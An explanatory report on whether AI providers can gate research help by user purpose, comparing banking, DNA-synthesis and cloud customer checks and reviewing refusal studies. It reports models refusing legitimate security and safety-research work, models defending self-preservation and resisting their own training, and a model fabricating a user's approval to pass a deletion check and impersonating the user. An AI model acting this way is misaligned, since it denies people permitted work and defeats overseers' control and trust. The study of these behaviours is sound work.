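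Commerce withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

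The episode had a lasting effect on other developers. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the order against Anthropic made the administration's review of new models voluntary in name only. The administration finished its framework for that review in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

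### Whether nationality checks were the obstacle

In its first statement, Anthropic gave no reason for cutting off Americans except "to ensure compliance". On 30 June it explained that the order had taken effect at once and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Rozenshtein had given the same explanation on 15 June. It is plausible, because the company could have guessed a user's country from an internet address or a payment card, but neither shows whether a person in Chicago is a citizen, a permanent resident or a student on a visa.

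Identity documents would have solved only part of the problem. About half of Americans lack a passport, and an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. Many people use Claude through an employer's account or inside another company's product, where Anthropic may not know who is typing. Banks and cloud companies have more experience of checking customers, but no provider could have introduced such checks in an hour and a half for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

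The penalties also made it risky to guess which users were foreign persons. Suppose, as an illustration, that a provider has a million users in the United States, that 40,000 of them are foreign persons under the rules, and that its check correctly classifies 99% of each group. It would wrongly exclude 9,600 entitled users and let in 400 people who were not entitled. Export law allows civil penalties of $300,000 or more for each violation, even an accidental one, so 400 violations could cost $120 million. Shutting the model down for everyone avoided the risk of these penalties.

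Whatever officials intended, the lack of nationality checks turned a ban on foreigners into a ban on everyone, and the dispute over safeguards kept the models offline for eighteen days. Anthropic did not announce a nationality check when it restored Fable 5. It changed the safeguards on what the model would answer, and the government then dropped the nationality rule altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials had wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and knew that a ban on foreigners would do it. The way the dispute ended is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it.

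### Gates that depend on missing facts

Export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, because inspectors can track equipment by its serial number. The deemed-export system is a partial exception because it controls speech and documents. It can do so because employers and universities know their staff and students, hold copies of their papers and can lose a great deal by breaking the rules. GAO's audits suggest that the system still works imperfectly. An AI company knows its own employees equally well and could have barred only the foreign ones from both models, but it couldn't sort its customers by nationality.

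Purpose would be harder to establish than nationality, which has a legal definition, rarely changes and appears in official records. Foreign nationals are also far more common among users than requests for restricted capabilities research are likely to be. In the illustration above, about 80% of the people the check excluded were foreign, whereas fewer than 3% of the flags were correct in the earlier example of a classifier for capabilities research.

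One advantage of a voluntary gate over the June order is that the provider can choose how many mistakes to accept. It faces no penalty when a capabilities researcher gets through, so it can let doubtful requests pass or send them to a weaker model. If a government made gating by purpose compulsory and punished each failure, providers would have good reason to do what Anthropic did in June and withhold the restricted help from everyone, including safety researchers.

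Lutnick's partial release on 26 June let Anthropic check users' organisations instead of their nationality. The company could tell which accounts belonged to the listed organisations, and it didn't need to know each employee's nationality because the exemption covered foreign staff. A provider could likewise give full help with safety research to staff at listed institutions. But that would bring back the institution test, which misses most safety researchers and cannot separate the two kinds of research inside one company.

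## Customer checks in banking, gene synthesis and cloud computing

When the Commerce Department's order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic had no quick way to find out which of its customers were foreign. A bank must establish who its customers are before it opens their accounts, and must also know what they want the accounts for. Companies that make DNA to order have adopted some of these checks, and in 2024 the US government proposed extending them to cloud computing. Banking has by far the longest record of such checks, including experiments in which researchers posed as suspicious customers.

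### What a bank has to know

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, requires US banks to do four things, according to its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. The bank must understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to judge the risk. It must then monitor the account and report suspicious transactions.

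Suppose a coffee importer opens a bank account and says it expects to receive about $200,000 a month from cafés and to pay growers in Colombia. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the bank should use this expected activity as a baseline for recognising suspicious transactions. If $2 million then arrives from a car dealer in another country, the bank has a reason to ask questions. The importer may have a good explanation, such as the sale of a warehouse. If the bank can find no reasonable explanation and the transaction is for $5,000 or more, it must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

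The bank records the customer's declared purpose and compares the customer's conduct with it for as long as the account is open, but it never has to prove that the customer intends to import coffee. For low-risk customers, it can often infer the purpose from the type of account. Riskier customers may have to supply financial statements, name their main trading partners and explain where their money came from. Banks update this information when they learn that something important has changed, and don't have to do so on a fixed schedule. A common sign of change is activity that does not fit the stated purpose.

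US officials have recently relaxed the rules on ownership. Since February 2026, banks have not had to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, and in November FinCEN proposed making that permanent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). In March 2025, FinCEN provisionally lifted the requirement for US companies to report their owners to the government, and a final rule in August 2026 made that change permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Investigators trying to find out who owns an American company will therefore depend more on the ownership information its bank collected.

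### A declared profile for a research user

An AI provider could ask its research users for a similar profile. A small non-profit might declare that it studies how models exploit faulty rewards, that four people will share the account, and that they train only small models on a single machine. The provider would expect a few hundred requests a week about reward models and modest experiments. If the account began sending thousands of requests about spreading one training run over a large cluster, the provider would ask why. The non-profit might reply that it had won a grant to repeat its experiment on a bigger model. A letter from the funder would be better evidence of this than the code.

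Checking an AI user's requests against their profile would be harder than checking a bank customer's payments. A payment has an amount, a date and a named recipient, whereas a request for help with code shows only part of a project. Researchers also change direction when an experiment fails, so honest users' requests would often not match their profiles.

Comparing a user's conduct with the profile can catch people who lie about their projects, but it can't determine whether a truthfully described project, such as training a more honest reward model, is safety or capabilities research.

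Banks also get outside help. FinCEN collects reports from about 335,000 institutions and other filers, so investigators can connect one person's accounts at several banks. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with each other about possible money laundering. AI providers have no comparable agency to report to when a user's research stops matching its description.

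### Researchers posing as customers

Know-your-customer rules also apply to firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company does no real business of its own but can hold bank accounts and property, so it is an effective way to hide money if nobody can trace its owner. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) cites a review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, less often, trusts. International standards therefore require firms that sell shell companies to identify the real owner.

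To find out whether the firms do so, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of them in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to buy a company and asked what identity documents they would need. All the consultants gave the same ordinary reasons for buying one, which were to limit their legal liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential.

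The researchers varied other details at random. The low-risk client came from a small, wealthy country with little corruption. A second client came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and said he worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Some clients offered to pay extra for confidentiality, and others mentioned the rules. Because the researchers assigned clients to firms at random, they could attribute any consistent difference in the replies to the client's profile.

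Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, according to Zimmerman in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. That includes the 22% of replying firms that asked for no identification at all. The rest of that 48% asked for identification but did not require a certified copy. The table gives the results outside the United States as shares of all emails sent.

| Client | Offered a company with no ID | Required certified ID | Refused | Did not reply |
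|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offered to pay extra | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The client who resembled a corrupt official was as likely to get an untraceable company as the low-risk client. Fewer firms refused him, but more ignored him, some perhaps because he looked risky. Firms were noticeably less willing to sell without identification to the client with the terrorism profile or the one who offered to pay extra.

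Most American firms did not answer, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to sell a company without any identification. The most careful sellers were in offshore tax havens, where a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about ten in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, link this to pressure from rich countries on the havens to tighten their laws, which suggests that rules can change behaviour when they are enforced.

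The same paper reports a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that led to an offer with no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share of firms that fully complied fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so this is weak evidence that compliance got worse. But neither figure improved, even though governments had tightened the rules considerably in the meantime.

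Banks can't excuse poor customer checks by pointing to light regulation, as company sellers in many countries could. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked internationally connected banks worldwide for accounts. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and the amount of money on offer made just as little difference. The researchers suggest that bank staff may simply follow routines.

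These experiments are discouraging for anyone who hopes to screen research users by purpose, because asking for a passport is much easier than judging a project. Reviewers at an AI company could likewise approve any application that is complete. An outside group could at least test for this by sending a provider the same project description under different affiliations, changing one detail to suggest capabilities research, and comparing the decisions.

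### Reports, costs and intercepted money

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $206 billion on compliance in 2023, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025). FF News reports that one check on a medium-risk business client costs a bank roughly $2,100 to $2,250, but the figure comes from Fenergo, which sells software for automating such checks and benefits if they look expensive.

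The authorities recover less than 5% of the money, according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. In the European Union, organised crime brings in at least €139 billion a year and governments confiscate under 2% of it, according to a working paper described in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. Both percentages are rough because criminal income has to be estimated. Confiscation also depends on police and courts as well as banks.

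Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no sign that laundering has become rarer or that launderers charge more for their services. Either change would have suggested that the checks deter laundering, which would make a low recovery rate matter less. Nazzari and Reuter blame weak supervision, major banks that repeatedly failed to meet their obligations, and the countries that created the control system but would not carry out critical parts of it themselves.

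### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Nazzari and Reuter's study also describes the harm to innocent customers. Maryland Today reports that a bank closed the account of Alida, a retiree and victim of identity theft, after someone deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name. No other bank in Maryland would take her, and for a time she could not get her social security payments. She needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name, and the bank never explained what it had done.

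Other customers lose service because they belong to a group that banks consider risky. Reuter gives the examples of a Russian student in America who receives money from home and a Somali refugee whose bank won't send money to his family because it can't rule out a link to terrorism. These examples show how the harm happens, but not how common it is.

Closing the student's account makes commercial sense for the bank, which earns little from it and could pay a large penalty if the money turned out to be criminal. An AI provider would have a similar reason to turn away safety researchers who were expensive to check, such as someone with no employer or a student at a university the provider had never heard of. A large company with a compliance department would get access much more easily, even if it did mostly capabilities research.

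US law forbids banks from telling customers that they are the subject of a suspicious activity report, and this secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. An AI provider would be free to explain its decisions, though it might not want to reveal what made it suspicious.

### The case for the checks

Defenders of the system can point to its use in criminal investigations. According to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people connected with banks' reports in the 2025 fiscal year, and courts convicted 2,795. Internal Revenue Service investigators found at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6% of the criminal cases they opened. Even Nazzari and Reuter agree that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises.

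Most of this help comes after investigators have a suspect. Only 11.7% of the Internal Revenue Service's new criminal investigations began with a bank's report. The reports also contain far more names than the police can pursue. About 20,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, roughly 0.4% of the year's total, concerned people under investigation in five major FBI programmes. The share that eventually proves valuable must be higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the same records and a report can become useful years later.

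The argument for deterrence is harder to test, because nobody can observe the launderers who gave up. About 1.25 million of the suspicions that banks reported in 2025 concerned structuring, in which customers split up cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. This suggests that criminals at least take notice of the rules. But structuring is also a way to evade the rules, and an AI user could likewise learn which requests attract attention and reword them.

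Evidence gathered for later use would be less useful to an AI provider than to the police. Money laundering is a crime and usually follows another crime that had victims, so someone eventually looks for the records. Capabilities research is legal, so if a gated user secretly trains a better model, there may be no complaint or investigation. The provider could use its records to show that a customer had lied on an application or broken its terms, but by then the customer would already have received the help.

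### Buyers of synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Most orders are harmless, but some contain "sequences of concern," which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent policies from the United States, Britain, an industry group and an international standards body. It finds that they agree on a tiered system in which sellers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order includes a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate use for it.

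To verify a buyer's purpose, a seller might confirm that the buyer works at a suitable laboratory and then ask the institution's biosafety officer about the project. US guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also recommends checking the legitimacy of each later recipient of the material and recording every transfer. Sellers therefore go further than banks in verifying purpose, but only for a small share of orders.

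These checks were voluntary for most of their history. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Members of an industry consortium that held most of the world market agreed to screen their orders. This put them at a disadvantage, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, because they had to pay experts to assess flagged orders while other sellers did not. The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper and screening makes up more of the price. An AI provider that paid specialists to review research projects would be at the same disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

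The White House tried to solve this by placing a condition on buyers. Under its April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from sellers that met its screening standards. The first stage was due in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But on 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, in the same order that stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

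The replacement came eighteen months later, on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must implement the policy, has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding.

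Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, acknowledges that audits have found gaps in the screening. The policy also leaves out anyone who does not receive federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the system to them. Hopkins expects American demand to have some influence abroad, because foreign sellers that want American customers may adopt the same checks.

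A condition on grants would most affect university safety researchers, who are more likely to have public grants. It would affect capabilities research much less, because private companies fund it.

### Customers of cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out the computing power that developers use to train AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so its developer stands out among a cloud company's customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers whose use passed a certain threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only the most advanced models. Egan and Heim also pointed out that a cloud company can cut off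 a customer at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back an exported chip.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the beneficial owners of foreign companies. They would have had to ask all their customers to find out which ones were foreign. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

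The identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training were based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. This removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place.

A cloud company knows how many chips a project is using and for how long, but it usually has no reason to read the customer's code. An AI provider can read the code a user submits for the same project, but often can't tell whether it will run on eight chips or eight thousand. If the user agreed to let the cloud company confirm the size of a training run, the AI provider could check a claim such as "we only train small models". This wouldn't show whether a large run was for safety research, but it would help the provider apply the kind of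 size threshold that exempts a non-profit's small experiments.

### Cost, liability and proof of purpose

The three systems differ in what a check costs, who is harmed if it fails, and how thoroughly anyone checks the customer's stated purpose.

| | Banks | DNA sellers | Cloud companies (2024 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | About $2,100–2,250 for a business client | Small for most orders, with expert time for flagged ones | No record, since this was only a proposal |
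| Who is liable | The bank | The buyer risks federal funding and the seller its approval | The cloud company |
| Purpose | Declared, then compared with conduct | Verified for sequences of concern | Not verified |

Checking all 10,000 research accounts in the earlier example as thoroughly as a bank checks a business would cost a provider $21 million, at $2,100 each. The provider could instead follow the DNA sellers by verifying everyone's identity for under $2 each, or under $20,000 in total, and investigating only the 59 accounts that had collected ten flags. Those investigations would cost about $124,000 at the bank's price and would give the 49 wrongly flagged safety researchers a chance to explain themselves. Wybitul similarly estimates that in biology, a provider could require verification for every question about pathogens and affect only 0.85% of queries.

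Liability has a large effect on how a company treats doubtful customers. US regulators fined TD Bank as part of a $3 billion settlement over its failure to stop money launderers, and penalties of that size help explain why other banks close accounts on thin evidence. US examiners try to limit this pressure. Under the FFIEC's manual, they should judge whether a bank's process for assessing customers is sound, and generally should not criticise individual decisions. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed focusing its enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster.

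Bank examiners judge a bank by its process, whereas export law can penalise a company for each violation. A government that made gating compulsory would do less harm to safety researchers if it followed the bank examiners' approach. But companies can satisfy a process standard with paperwork. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules, complaining in 2021 that most banks and companies take "a basic tick-box approach".

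DNA sellers can verify purpose because each order is for a specific product and someone at the buyer's institution is responsible for its safe use. A biosafety officer can say whether the laboratory has an approved project that needs that sequence. Few universities have anyone with the same responsibility for AI training code. An AI provider could ask a supervisor or funder to confirm that a project exists and that the applicant works on it. The provider would still have to decide for itself whether the project was safety research, and the supervisor who vouched would usually have a stake in that decision.

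## Tests of whether AI systems can judge a user's purpose

An AI model might be able to make some of these decisions for the provider. It can read a whole request in seconds, including anything the user has written about the project, so a gate could consider the user's explanation every time. Several recent experiments test how models respond to such explanations. The simplest add a reason for the task without changing the task itself.

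### Adding a reason to the same request

The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports that in 2025 a researcher who was building a dataset asked four models to turn harmful queries into safe ones of the same length and technical level. The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing safeguards. When the prompt also contained the words "for AI safety research", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse, but it gave poorer or incomplete answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

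Each model received the same 100 items three times, which shows how consistent it is on those items but not whether the effect would appear on other tasks. The prompts also contained harmful text, so the phrase may have drawn the models' attention to that text instead of making them doubt the researcher. And since the experiment tested only one phrase, any stated reason might have had the same effect, with or without the word "safety".

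*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found something similar in computer security. It analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of other requests. Students might have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for riskier things, so the researchers rewrote the requests that mentioned it to remove the claim. Refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself accounted for about four-fifths of the difference.

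This evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The published averages imply that only about 135 requests contained a claim of authorisation, so removing the claim prevented about eleven refusals. The study's most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined such a claim with words like "exploit" or "payload", seems to come from only about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a justification as confirmation that a request is sensitive, or may have learned to treat justifications as suspect because attackers often invent them. When they tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, a measure of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572, partly because few requests contained either. The models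 seem to have responded mainly to how closely a request resembled an attack, and defenders' requests often resemble attacks.

### Refusing to help with safety research

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested requests for AI research directly. They placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI company. Another model played the users and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. The activities, such as writing training data or summarising experiments, stayed the same while the aim of the research varied. Some projects had general aims, such as making a model better at mathematics. Others had safety aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less likely to report wrongdoing that had not happened.

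Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety projects much more often than the general ones, which is the opposite of what a gate meant to favour safety research should do. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far fewer projects of either kind. Overall, refusal rates were no different when the research would change the assistant itself than when it would change another model. When the first two models explained their refusals, they sometimes defended self-preservation as valid, objected to helping with their own training, or asked for human approval of such a far-reaching change.

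The difference probably overstates how often these models would refuse safety research in general, because the researchers chose safety aims that had already produced unusual behaviour in earlier tests. Changing the aim also changed the task, since training a model to care less about its own survival is different work from training it to do mathematics. The models could therefore have been reacting to the content of the task rather than its purpose.

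Souly and colleagues also describe two cases of refusal from their own work. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 would not help format text that described the test scenarios. In the second, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, while Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. These are only anecdotes, but in the second case two models responded differently to the same explanation, which neither could check.

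Newer Claude models seem to refuse requests for help with AI safety research less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test that used single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic had tested this way. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than all the older models.

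This test measures willingness to help with safety research, so a model that helped with everything would get a perfect score. To find out whether Fable 5 can recognise safety research, Anthropic would also have to send it closely matched requests for capabilities research and compare the refusal rates. The test's requests were also easier to judge than many real ones. For example, a researcher who asks why a training job crashed may never mention what the model is for.

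### Changing the subject and the aim

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task the same and changes its subject. It contains 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on the US list of select agents. All three requests present the work as legitimate research. The researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

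They also wrote 15 requests that covered the same kinds of dangerous subject but openly aimed at harm, with no medical or defensive context. Comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how much a model's answer depends on the apparent aim. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Harmless subject, research aim | Dangerous subject, research aim | Dangerous subject, harmful aim |
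|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Gemini and Nemotron helped with most research on dangerous subjects and refused most requests with a harmful aim. Grok's answers depended more on the subject, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request that involved a dangerous subject. Gemini and Nemotron therefore come closest to gating by purpose, but this stops only people who reveal a harmful aim. Someone planning harm could describe the work as vaccine research, and a capabilities researcher usually has no harmful aim to hide.

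The newer Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than Opus 4.5 but not more discerning. Both models refused every request about a dangerous subject, but Opus 4.7 also refused 76.6% of the requests about harmless subjects, compared with 32.9% for Opus 4.5. Weidener and colleagues classified 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals under the same reason, an appeal to safety policy. They think this points to a filter that uses a few standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning.

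They also tested whether the developer's standing instructions to the model affected refusals, using four alternative versions on 36 of the requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models tested, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. A user would struggle to get past a gate as stable as Claude's with a false explanation, but an honest explanation would probably not make much difference either.

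Current models can evidently follow an argument about why a request is justified, at least in some settings. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help in getting around a rule. Models helped with 4.2% of requests when the rule was ordinary and 24.6% when the circumstances showed that it was unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The increase was much larger when the answer required no dangerous knowledge (from 7.1% to 40.4%) than when it did (from 2.8% to 12.0%). On requests that required no dangerous knowledge, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1.4% to 50.2%. However, the circumstances were part of the request, and a user could have made them up.

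### Believing claims of authority

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an audit in which an investigator model probed each Claude model in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scored the behaviour. One score measured how readily a model treated an unverifiable claim of authority or permission as verified and then did something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5.

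The company considers this result worrying. The judge applies every measure to every session, including those where nobody claims any authority, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and don't show how often a false claim would succeed. The audit also found that Mythos 5.1 was about as uncooperative as other recent models, so its greater trust did not noticeably reduce wrongful refusals.

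A model can get better at refusing harmful requests or at accepting harmless ones without getting worse at the other, though this doesn't always happen. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, it reported that Opus 5 still handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models. Better judgement can help only when the request contains some sign of what the user wants.

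A claim about purpose may also come from an AI agent rather than a person. Anthropic found two relevant cases while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In the other, the model posed as the user to a second agent. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish its assigned task. But researchers increasingly work through agents, so an agent could give a provider a false statement of purpose on behalf of an honest researcher.

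### Why a free claim is worth so little

If writing "for safety research" gets a user more help, capabilities researchers have a reason to write it too. If it makes no difference, safety researchers gain nothing by explaining their work. If it leads to more refusals, as it did for two models in the 2025 experiment, the effect is worse still, because honest users learn to leave the phrase out and the provider knows less about them.

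Suppose 100 people ask for help with pretraining code, and 20 of them are safety researchers. At first, 18 of the safety researchers and 8 of the others mention safety. A provider that believed them would be right about 18 of 26 people, or 69%. Once people learn that mentioning safety gets them help, all 100 do it. Only 20% of the claims are then true, the same as the share of safety researchers among everyone asking, so the claims no longer help the provider identify them.

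A claim is useful to the extent that safety researchers make it more often than other people do. In the example, they were at first nine times as likely to make it (90% against 10%), but later both groups were equally likely to make it. If the requests are otherwise the same, a more capable model cannot tell the two groups apart. The provider needs evidence that is easy for honest users to produce and hard for everyone else.

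Outside verification can provide evidence of a user's purpose. Campbell, the lead researcher on the security study, argues in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026) that authorisation should reach an AI system as a separate signal and not just as text in the prompt. Verified-access programmes for biologists and security specialists already work roughly this way. Suppose that 20 of 100 users are safety researchers, and that 16 of them, but only 4 of the other 80 users, can get a university or funder to confirm that they have a safety project. If the provider helped only users with confirmation, 80% of the people it helped would be safety researchers, even after everyone had learned the rule. The other four safety researchers would get no help because nobody would vouch for them.

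A provider can also check some claims afterwards, as the new biology policy allows. If it investigates one claim in ten and always detects a lie, the penalty must be more than ten times as bad for the user as the help was valuable in order to deter lying. Losing an account is unlikely to be that bad.

An AI system could also give help that suits only the declared purpose. A user who claims to be studying a small model could get training code that runs on a single machine. A team building a large model would gain little from making the same claim.

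A long record of conduct is harder to fake than a one-sentence statement of purpose. Someone who wanted to pass as an interpretability researcher might have to spend months asking sensible questions about interpretability, and a few answers about pretraining would not be worth that effort. Campbell and colleagues recommend using longer conversations to judge intent, but their own study used single requests. The UK institute and Anthropic's audit used simulated sessions, which are longer than single requests but much shorter than a customer's history. None of these tests measures how well a model could judge an account's purpose from months of requests.

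A new researcher who has just opened an account would have no such record, and a leading developer's pretraining team could borrow an account on which its safety colleagues had built an excellent one.

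## Anthropic's limits on help with frontier model development

A provider can restrict help with AI research without judging anyone's purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. The safeguard is a direct test of whether a provider can withhold help with capabilities research from the public.

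### The first version

The safeguard was initially hidden from users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which said that Fable 5 would keep answering flagged requests rather than switch to another model. Anthropic would make the answers less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

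Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. Steering vectors adjust the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the provider trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so it could apply the change only to flagged requests. A user who asked how to speed up a training script across a thousand chips might then get a script that worked but ran more slowly than the best one Fable could have written.

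Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large. If they made up the full 0.1% and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3%.

Under the second estimate, a provider with 300,000 business customers could have up to 300 in the affected group, far more than the number of companies that train leading models. If 300 were affected, some would be smaller developers or people whose work the classifier had mislabelled. Neither estimate gives the share of affected requests that Anthropic meant to catch.

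### The reasons and the contract

Anthropic's main stated reason for the limits was its worry about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, which it set out in its February risk report. The original text added that recent models could accelerate their own development.

The company also pointed to its existing contracts. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, and appear to count training any AI model as competition. Read literally, they would cover a student who asks Claude for help training a small model for a course, so the classifier is much narrower than the contract it helps to enforce. It also acts sooner, because a company that relies on a contract can sue or close the account only after it discovers the breach, and by then the developer already has the code.

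After the launch, a spokesperson said the limits were also meant to protect the lead that the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Claude should not, for example, help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Understanding AI had likewise inferred, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China.

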